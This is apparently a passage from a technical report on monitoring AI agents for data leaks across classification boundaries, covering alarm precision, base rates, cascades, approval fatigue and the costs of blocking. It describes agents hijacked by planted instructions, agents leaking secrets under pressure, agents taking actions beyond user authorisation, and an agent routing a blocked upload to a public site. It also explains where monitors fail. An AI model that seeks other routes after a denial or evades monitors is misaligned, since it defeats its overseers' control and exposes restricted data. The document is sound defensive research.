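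A reviewer for boundary crossings could let ordinary software compare labels with clearances, roughly as FlowSeal does, and judge only what that software can't, such as whether "a little over eighty thousand" comes from the salary file.

### Who may review the trace

To make that judgement, the reviewer has to read the salary file, or the relevant part of it, so it needs clearance for the data like any other reader. If a company sends Restricted traces to an outside provider's language model without a contract that covers them, the monitor itself moves data across a classification boundary, even when the session is harmless.

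Abbasi and colleagues ran Llama locally on a single graphics processor and Claude through its provider's API. A company could choose a local model to keep its traces in-house. In this study, Llama produced more false alarms than Claude on AgentDojo and fewer on AgentDrift, so the effect of that choice on accuracy would depend on the company's own sessions.

Another option is to show the reviewer less. Zavrak notes that a detector may have only metadata to use where a company restricts access to content, but his metadata detector reached an AUROC of only about 0.64. In Abbasi and colleagues' setup, AlignmentCheck reads the arguments of calls but not their results. This keeps the salary file from the reviewer, but in variant A the salary still reaches the reviewer because the proposed post is an argument. The reviewer also can't compare the post with the file.

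The reviewer's output also needs a classification label. An alarm containing the sentence "the post reveals the new analyst's salary of $84,000" is Restricted, and sending it to a general security channel would repeat the leak. An alarm containing only a session number and file names is safer, although even a file name can be sensitive.

Under Denning's rule, a detector trained on Restricted sessions is also Restricted. Detectors can store parts of their training data. Agent-Sentry's allowlist can contain real account numbers and credentials, and a word model keeps a vocabulary taken from the traces. A company that shares one detector between departments should check what the detector has retained.

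Human reviewers face the strictest version of this problem when each file has its own list of permitted readers. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Carla, only Ben may see the whole trace if an agent reads both the salary file and the supplier contract. But if the agent works with its user's permissions, Ben is also the only one of the three who could have started the session, so he would be reviewing his own work. To get an independent review, the company has to give someone else access to both files. A security team that reviews every agent would need access to nearly everything the agents can read, which would make the team's accounts a valuable target.

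## How many alarms are false

If boundary crossings are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when it flags only a small share of harmless sessions. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and 20 of them contain a crossing. A monitor with a recall of 80% flags 16 of the 20. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it also flags about 200 of the 9,980 harmless sessions. Only 16 of the roughly 216 alarms are correct, a precision of about 7.4%.

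The same steps work for any number of sessions. The share of all sessions that are true alarms is prevalence × recall, and the share that are false alarms is (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate. Therefore

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

In the example, perfect recall would add only four true alarms and raise precision to 9.1%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would remove about 100 false alarms and raise precision to 13.8%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.16%.

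Precision also depends on how many crossings occur, even if the monitor stays the same. With 200 crossings a day instead of 20, it would be 45%, and with two it would be under 1%. A company that prevents most of its leaks should therefore expect a larger share of its alarms to be false afterwards.

The next table applies the formula to detectors from the earlier sections, using their published recall and false-positive rates. Most of these rates come from tests on hijacked agents, and NeuroTaint's come from tests of whether a source's content reached a sink. None of the tests measured crossings of classification boundaries, and they differ too much to rank the detectors.

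| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence | Precision at 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rules on AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| NeuroTaint | 93.5% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| Zavrak's decision trees | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Agent-Sentry, own benchmark | 96.8% | 3.6% | 35.4% | 5.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, other benchmarks | 90.9% | 35.6% | 5.0% | 0.5% |

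NeuroTaint's published precision was 92.1%, because half the scenarios in its benchmark contained a real flow.

### The base-rate argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

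Axelsson imagined a small computer site that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless events raises about one false alarm a day, so about a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.

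Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 while finding at least half of the intrusions. He also expected that staff who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore the alarms, even if they had time to investigate every one.

A company learns less from the absence of an alarm than it might expect. In the example with 10,000 sessions, 99.96% of the sessions without an alarm are harmless, but so are 99.8% of all sessions, and the monitor has still missed four crossings.

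### Checking every call

A monitor that can stop an agent has to check calls before the software sends them, so one harmless session gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the relation for n calls whose errors are independent:

share of harmless sessions flagged = 1 − (1 − false-positive rate per call)ⁿ

If the monitor wrongly flags each harmless call independently with a probability of 1%, a harmless session of 50 calls has a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of raising at least one false alarm. The company in the example would have about 3,900 such sessions each day. To keep false alarms to 2% of harmless sessions, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 2,500.

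False alarms in the same session are seldom independent, because whatever confused the monitor once may still be in the agent's context at the next call. Gao also gives limits that don't assume independence. If each of 50 calls has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the share of harmless sessions flagged could range from 1%, if all the false alarms fell in the same few sessions, to 50%, if no session had more than one.

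In Raghav's *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), one agent held a secret, such as a deployment token, that it was told never to share. Another agent asked for it for up to 20 rounds. Before each output, a small classifier used the first agent's activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) to predict whether the output would contain the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 5% of calls in practice sessions where nobody asked for the secret.

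On new sessions with Qwen3-32B, the classifier caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. Sessions in which the agent was asked but never leaked had a median of 23 calls, and 59% of them had at least one false alarm. If errors were independent, the figure would have been about 69%, but the alarms clustered. Even 59% is far too many if each alarm stops the agent.

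Raghav then chose a stricter threshold to flag only about one in 20 of the sessions without a leak, but it caught only 26% of the leaking sessions. Even this result is optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold using the test sessions. A threshold chosen using the training sessions flagged 29% of the sessions without a leak.

These tests come closer to measuring boundary crossings than most work on hijacking does, because they check whether a secret reaches an agent that shouldn't have it. But every secret was a random string without a classification label, and all six scenarios used the same basic task.

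A company can also check fewer calls. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether some of the coding agent's actions may go ahead, but Anthropic explains that fixed rules allow most actions, including reading and searching files, before they reach the classifier. A boundary monitor can similarly check only calls to sinks, because only those can complete a crossing, though it still has to record reads. If five of a session's 50 calls go to sinks, a 1% error rate on those five would flag 4.9% of harmless sessions.

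Figures from real use are rare and hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer team counted denials by auto mode in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. This isn't a false-positive rate, because some of those denials may have been correct, but it suggests that checking individual actions can affect a noticeable share of sessions.

### Rare attacks in the tests by Abbasi and colleagues

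Abbasi and colleagues also calculated how the detectors they tested on hijacked agents would perform if attacks were rare. In the eleven earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

The next table assumes that 2% of sessions are hijacked. The rates come from AgentDrift, with the same thresholds and decision rule as in the previous section.

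| Detector | AUROC | Alarms per 1,000 sessions | Precision | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 294 | 5.4% | 17.5 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 203 | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 58 | 23.8% | 3.2 |
| Word model | 0.999 | 15 | 100% | 0 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 233 | 7.3% | 12.8 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 324 | 5.4% | 17.5 |

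The combined model has an AUROC of 0.879. At 2% prevalence, there are 49 harmless sessions for every hijacked one, and on average about six of them score higher than the hijacked session. AUROC stays the same as attacks become rarer, but precision falls. At 0.1% prevalence, the combined model's precision would be 0.4%, or one real attack in every 250 alarms.

The word model's perfect precision is not a counterexample, because it depended on phrases introduced by how the benchmark was made. The model was also tested on only 825 harmless sessions, and raising no false alarms on that many is compatible with a true precision as low as 77%.

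On AgentDojo, the benchmark of recorded agent runs, AlignmentCheck's precision at the same prevalence was 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude. The 95% confidence interval with Claude is 20.3% to 59.1%, so we can't tell from these data whether most of its alarms would be false. AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless runs, and when attacks are rare, a few more or fewer false alarms in such a small sample change the estimate considerably.

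Setting a low false-positive rate in the first place requires a lot of harmless sessions. Gao derives the minimum number a company needs before it can set a threshold and be reasonably confident that the rate won't exceed a chosen limit:

number of harmless sessions ≥ log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − limit)

Limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 sessions, and limiting it to 2% requires 149. The 0.16% rate that would make half the alarms real in the example requires about 1,870. With the minimum number of sessions, the threshold has to be the highest score among them. The formula assumes that the sessions are independent and resemble future ones, and it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch anything at that threshold.

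In one of Gao's own tests on hijacked agents, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one of ten attack attempts had succeeded. Its threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 5%. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore treats the result as insufficiently supported. Two other detectors in the same study had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to limit them to 10%.

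### Hard negatives

A detector's false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues' combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. Its precision at 2% prevalence therefore depends on what share of the harmless sessions are hard negatives.

| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
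|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

The precision changes threefold even though the detector and the attack rate stay the same. A company with many hard negatives could get much worse results than a published average.

The hard negatives come from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). In one of them, a user asks an agent to summarise an email thread and send the summary to two colleagues. An email in the thread includes a request to forward a document to the company's audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. Both could appear in an attack, but every recipient belongs to the company and every action fits the user's request. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that the language model they used to screen their data misclassified the hard negatives.

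Some of these sessions might violate classification boundaries. The benchmark labels a message as safe partly because its recipients share the user's email domain. A colleague with the right domain can still lack clearance for the data, so a boundary monitor trained on the benchmark would learn to ignore crossings inside the company. Hard negatives for a boundary monitor should resemble variant B, the approved meeting time.

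Filtering sessions first can improve precision because it raises the prevalence of crossings among those that remain. Suppose a rule about call order narrows the company's 10,000 sessions to 500 and keeps all 20 crossings. A second detector with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on those 500 would raise 16 true alarms and about 10 false ones, a precision of about 62%.

But the 480 harmless sessions that pass the filter are mostly hard negatives, since each contains a restricted read followed by a write to a less restricted place. If the second detector flagged 38.7% of them, as the combined model did with its hard negatives, it would raise about 186 false alarms and precision would fall back to 7.9%. The second detector would have fewer sessions to check, but the alarms sent to reviewers would be no more precise.

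The second detector has to use information that the first one lacked. Raghav tried stopping an agent only when two detectors reading the same input agreed. At the same limit on false alarms, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking sessions, while the original classifier alone caught 10. In the personnel example, a useful second check would compare the post with the salary file or look up the manager's approval.

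### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

The cloud data company Snowflake published one of the few reviews of alarms on real agent sessions. Its detector reconstructs the sequence of an agent's goals, decisions and actions from the trace. The company ran the detector on a fixed set of internal data. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, including the original requests, the agents' actions, any evidence of authorisation, and the outcomes.

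| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The precision was between 3.4%, if none of the 28 unresolved sessions was a real case, and 8.0%, if all of them were. At least nine in ten alarms were therefore about authorised work.

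The detector targets cyber misuse, in which a person directs an agent towards an offensive or unauthorised goal. It doesn't check whether data has crossed a classification boundary. The confirmed cases also included agents that went beyond the apparent scope of their task and attempts that other controls had blocked.

Snowflake says these results don't measure the detector's accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions, the reviewers used a conservative standard, and some cases stayed unresolved. The company doesn't report how many sessions the detector examined in total or how many real cases it missed, so the review doesn't provide a false-positive rate or recall.

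The reasons for the false alarms may still apply elsewhere. Most of the flagged work was legitimate but used the same techniques as misuse, such as checking permissions, reviewing security or troubleshooting a system. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence could replace knowing who had asked for the work and whether they were allowed to. It plans to add ownership, authorisation, requested scope and effect to the evidence before a case goes to a reviewer.

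In its list of future work, the same post mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models but doesn't specify the mix of cases behind that figure. Accuracy is a poor measure when real cases are rare. In the company with 20 crossings in 10,000 sessions, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.8% accurate.

### Why authorised transfers are the hardest false alarms

Better text comparison can remove the false alarm in variant B but not the one in variant C, the payroll transfer. That alarm is false only because of a contract that the trace doesn't contain.

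*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which concerns unapproved AI agents on company computers, likewise argues that authorisation depends on identity and policy, not on behaviour. In its evaluation, an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, but to different remote services. A detector that ignored which service each contacted could only flag both or neither. Such a detector also could not distinguish a payroll transfer to the contracted firm from one to an impostor with a similar name.

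Raghav's classifier also failed to separate permitted from forbidden disclosures. In new sessions, it flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures made right after the agent had read the secret, whether or not the rules allowed them. When the agent hadn't just read the secret, it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. That difference may not be due to permission, because nobody had pressured the agent in the permitted cases.

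Authorised transfers can cause most of the alarms even if they are a small share of sessions. Suppose 500 of the company's 9,980 harmless sessions are transfers like variant C and the monitor flags 97% of them. That adds 485 false alarms to the roughly 190 from other sessions, and precision falls from 7.4% to 2.3%. The 500 is an assumption, but payroll, invoices and backups are routine work in many companies, and more than half of GPT-5.4's credential copies in the MCPHunt tests were transfers that the task required.

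A register of contracts and approvals would remove many of these alarms. If it correctly cleared 90% of the 500 transfers before the monitor judged them, about 49 of these alarms would remain, along with the detector's other false alarms, and precision would recover to 6.3%.

### Why the prevalence is unknown

The examples above assume 20 crossings in 10,000 sessions because nobody has published a real figure. Axelsson also lacked a real figure in 1999 and assumed an intrusion count that seemed reasonable. Abbasi and colleagues describe the real share of hijacked sessions as unknown but probably small. They chose a range of 1% to 10% for their calculations, with the lower end determined by how much test data they had.

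Benchmarks can't show how common real cases are in practice, because researchers decide how many to include. They don't always provide a false-positive rate either. Li and colleagues report a 0% rate of copying in a harmless version of the MCPHunt workspace, but the labelling software is written to set that rate to zero, even if it finds a test credential in an outgoing call.

A company can't simply read the prevalence from its own alarms. Rearranging the earlier calculation gives

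prevalence = (share of sessions flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, the monitor flags 2.16% of sessions. If the company knew the false-positive rate was exactly 2%, it could correctly estimate 20 crossings a day. If it believed the rate was 1.9%, it would estimate about 33, and at 2.1%, about 7. Few companies will know their false-positive rate to a tenth of a percentage point.

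Reviewing a random sample avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. With 20 crossings in 10,000 sessions, a sample of 1,000 contains two on average and has a 13.5% chance of containing none. A company that found none in 1,000 could say with 95% confidence only that crossings occurred in fewer than about 0.3% of sessions, or 30 a day. The sample has to include sessions without alarms, because that is where the missed crossings are.

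The reviewers also have to agree whether authorised transfers such as variant C count as crossings. Otherwise, two companies with identical traces could report very different prevalence figures.

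## What each response to an alarm costs

A monitor can be worth running even if most of its alarms are false, provided the response to each alarm causes little disruption. Logging a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but ending a session in the middle of a payroll run can leave staff unpaid. The table compares six responses.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What happens if the crossing is real |
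|---|---|---|
| Log the call | Almost none | The data leaves, and nobody acts until someone reads the log |
| Alert an analyst | Review time | The data has usually left before the analyst looks, so the analyst can only limit the damage |
| Ask the user | An interruption and, over time, a habit of approving | The call waits, but the user may approve it |
| Redact the data | A damaged result, such as a payroll file with no salaries | The message goes out with any restricted data the monitor didn't recognise |
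| Block the call | A retry, or a task the agent can't finish | The data stays where it is, but the agent may look for another route |
| End the session | All the unfinished work | The agent can't try again |

### When to intervene

Let p be the probability that a call completes a real crossing, c the cost of intervening when the call is harmless, and L the loss that intervening prevents when the crossing is real. Letting the call through has an expected cost of p × L. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Intervening is therefore cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

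p > c / (c + L)

With c = 10 and L = 10,000, in any currency, the threshold is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. At that threshold, the company accepts roughly 1,000 false interventions for each crossing it stops. If the company in the previous section's example intervened on all 16 true alarms and roughly 200 false ones, it would spend about 2,000 a day on the false alarms and prevent 160,000 in losses.

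With 20 crossings in 10,000 sessions, a random session has a 0.2% chance of containing one. That is above the threshold, so without a monitor the company would do better to intervene in every session than in none. If the monitor raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.04%, and the company can leave the session alone.

Both the loss prevented and the cost of a false alarm depend on the response. If an alert reaches an analyst after the contractors have read the salary, acting on it may prevent only a tenth of the loss, which raises the threshold to 10/1,010, or about 1%. If ending a long session wastes 500 worth of work, the threshold is 500/10,500, or 4.8%. A probability high enough to justify blocking one call may therefore be too low to justify ending the session. The rule also needs a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one, so a score of 0.05 doesn't necessarily mean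 that one in 20 such calls is a crossing.

### Limited reviewer time

For alerts, the threshold also depends on how many the analysts can read. Suppose each review costs 10 and the day's 216 alarms fall into these groups:

| Chance that an alarm is real | Alarms | Crossings among them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 |
| 12.5% | 40 | 5 |
| About 2% | 156 | 3 |

A team with time for 60 reviews should take the first two groups, where it will find 13 of the 16 crossings. The time limit raises its threshold from about 0.1% to above 2%, because reviewing a 2% alarm would mean skipping a 12.5% one. Skipping that review adds an expected loss of 1,250 (0.125 × 10,000), much more than the 10 that the analyst's time costs.

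The 156 unread alarms include three crossings. Reviewing them all would cost 1,560 and prevent a loss of up to 30,000, or 3,000 if the reviews come too late to prevent more than a tenth of the loss. Hiring another analyst would pay for itself either way, but only barely if the reviews come late.

Companies already have this problem with data-loss-prevention software. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of 433 IT and security professionals about such software in general, not about agents. Among respondents who had experienced data loss, 16% said the software had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes this as 16% of detections, but the question covered only each respondent's most significant incident. Incidents that the software blocks in time are seldom the most significant,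 so the 16% is probably lower than the share of all attempted leaks that it blocks.

*Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that most alerts were false positives for 54% of the survey's respondents, and that 21% linked staff departures to the burden of alerts. Security teams had met resistance to enforcement at 71% of organisations, and 54% of all respondents had relaxed enforcement in some way. Only 22% strictly blocked generative AI tools, which 48% ranked as the top risk. Removable media came last, with 10% ranking it as the top risk, yet 31% strictly blocked it. This makes some sense under the threshold rule if blocking USB drives interrupts little work. Jazz, which sponsored the survey, has an interest in these findings because it advertises its product as an answer to noisy alerts.

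### Asking the user

Asking the user can prevent a crossing, but only if the user reads the question. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

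Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The experiment didn't test whether people or the classifier would stop data from crossing classification boundaries.

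Approval fatigue raises the threshold for asking the user, because each needless question makes later ones less useful. If a tired user refuses only 5% of real crossings, asking about one prevents an average loss of 500 instead of 10,000, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 2%.

Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the agent had acted under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, such as a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A monitor that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat such approvals as authorisation.

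Letting users set rules in advance reduces the number of questions but may not improve the answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information.

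The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. The rules didn't reliably reduce total time once the time spent setting them was included.

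A more informative prompt seems to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied a problem close to variant A, the leaked salary. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the report contains.

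Eighty volunteers each judged six harmless and six forbidden requests, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

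Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have reduced forbidden approvals further, but the adjusted 95% credible interval for that difference runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either of the last two prompts. Real users would probably do worse, because half the requests in the study were forbidden and real crossings are likely to be much rarer.

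The user may also lack the authority to approve the transfer. In variant B, a manager approved sharing the meeting time. If the monitor prompts only the employee who started the session, that employee's approval doesn't declassify anything.

### Asking less often

Label policies can reduce the number of approval requests by allowing calls that clearly comply. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AgentDojo tasks without attacks. It measured how many approvals an agent needed in total across the tasks it completed, and what share of tasks it completed without needing approval. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

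| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES, the Microsoft system that hides untrusted data in variables. It tells the model each tool's policy and the label on the model's context, so the model can plan around calls that would need approval. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once. If a harmless email from an outsider lists ten tasks, one question about the email can replace ten questions about the resulting calls. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. With approvals allowed, it completed 73.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than FIDES's 75.7%.

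Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests exaggerated how much label checks reduce the work agents finish. Those tests compared a protected agent that couldn't ask for approval with an unprotected agent that didn't need it. Many real products ask for approval before consequential actions, and an agent that did so would finish only about a quarter of its work on these tasks if nobody answered.

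The savings may be smaller for classification boundaries. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users lower a confidentiality label in advance, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. They also use the FIDES policy that lets variant A through if the company trusts its own files. A policy that stopped variant A would need more approvals. They also assume that people always answer correctly, which is optimistic given the results with Anthropic's testers.

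### Redacting and blocking

Redaction suits variant A because the contractors still get their project update. In variant C, the payroll firm would receive a file without salaries, which might go unnoticed until payday, whereas blocking the transfer would at least cause a visible failure.

In the live pilot by Li and colleagues described earlier, blocking writes that contained known credentials cut the share of unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 10.8 to 48.8 points). The guard blocked 49 attempts, and 69.2% of the 39 guarded runs had at least one block. In 12 pairs of runs only the unguarded run was unsafe, and in one pair only the guarded run was.

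The agent completed the task in 30 runs (76.9%) without the guard and 31 (79.5%) with it. The interval for the difference extends from a loss of 15.4 percentage points to a gain of 20.5, so blocking could still spoil a substantial number of tasks. As in the earlier test of prompt instructions, a file with placeholders instead of the credentials might have counted as a success. Li and colleagues ran the two halves of the pilot one after the other, with different versions of their code. Because the guard reacted only to known credentials, the pilot also provides little evidence about the harm false alarms cause.

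Blocking a call can also lead an agent to try a riskier destination. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped the second attempt. A false alarm on the internal upload could have had the same effect, although a monitor didn't cause the failure in this case. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for other paths after a denial, so a monitor has to keep checking after it blocks a call.

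Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the product is designed to limit the disruption from false alarms. When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than evade the block, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If every false alarm ended the session and the errors were independent, a session of 50 harmless calls would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.996⁵⁰) of being ended by a false alarm.

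After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if no one is available. In a payroll transfer like variant C, the agent has no safer alternative to offer, so it could quickly reach three denials. An overnight payroll run would then stop if no one was available.

### Cascades

Careful checks take time and money, so many systems use a cascade, in which every call gets a quick, inexpensive check and only suspicious calls get a careful one. In auto mode, a language model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the same model examines the call again and reasons at length.

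| Stages used | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would flag about 850 for the second, which would clear all but about 40. The second stage also clears some real cases, and it can't catch any that the first stage didn't flag. The figures for overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user authorised, come from only 52 cases.

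Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the threshold rule's costs. If 20 of 10,000 calls are data theft, with c = 10 and L = 10,000, the first stage alone would cost about 12,100, with 8,500 from false alarms and 3,600 from missed thefts. Both stages together would cost about 11,800, with 400 from false alarms and 11,400 from missed thefts. These totals are nearly equal, so the second stage is worthwhile mainly if frequent false alarms do extra harm, such as driving users to switch the monitor off.

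If two checks make independent errors, their rates multiply. Suppose a cheap check flags 95% of crossings and 10% of harmless sessions, and a careful check flags 90% and 2%:

- combined recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%
- combined false-positive rate = 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%

In the company with 10,000 sessions and 20 crossings, this gives about 17 true alarms and 20 false ones, a precision of 46%.

But both checks may fail on the same sessions. For example, both will flag variant C if neither has access to the payroll contract. If the first check also flags every harmless session that the careful check flags, the combined false-positive rate is 2%, not 0.2%. The cascade then raises about 200 false alarms, and precision falls to about 8%. To calculate the combined rate correctly, a company has to multiply the first check's false-positive rate by the careful check's false-positive rate on sessions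 the first check has already flagged, which it has to measure separately.

Auto mode's two stages receive the same input, so they are likely to share some errors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Another model given the same conversation could easily make the same mistake.

Correlated errors also make a second check less likely to catch what the first one missed. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers refused six of those, but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been independent of auto mode's misses.

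### Added delay

A live check delays harmless calls as well as real crossings. In a cascade,

average delay per call = time for the cheap check + share passed on × time for the careful check

Agent-Sentry's language model judged 3.1% of decisions and took about 1.2 seconds for each, which added an average of 0.04 seconds per decision to the time taken by the other checks. For the shopping agent, it judged 15% of decisions and added an average of 0.18 seconds. If each of the company's 10,000 daily sessions made 50 such decisions, the language model would add a total of about 5.2 hours of waiting a day at the 3.1% rate, or about 167 hours if it judged every decision.

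People are much slower. If a monitor asked the user about 2% of calls and each answer took 38.6 seconds, as with the detailed log in Hossain and colleagues' study, the average delay would be about 0.8 seconds per call. This assumes someone is there to answer. An agent that asks at midnight may wait until morning, even if the transfer was harmless.
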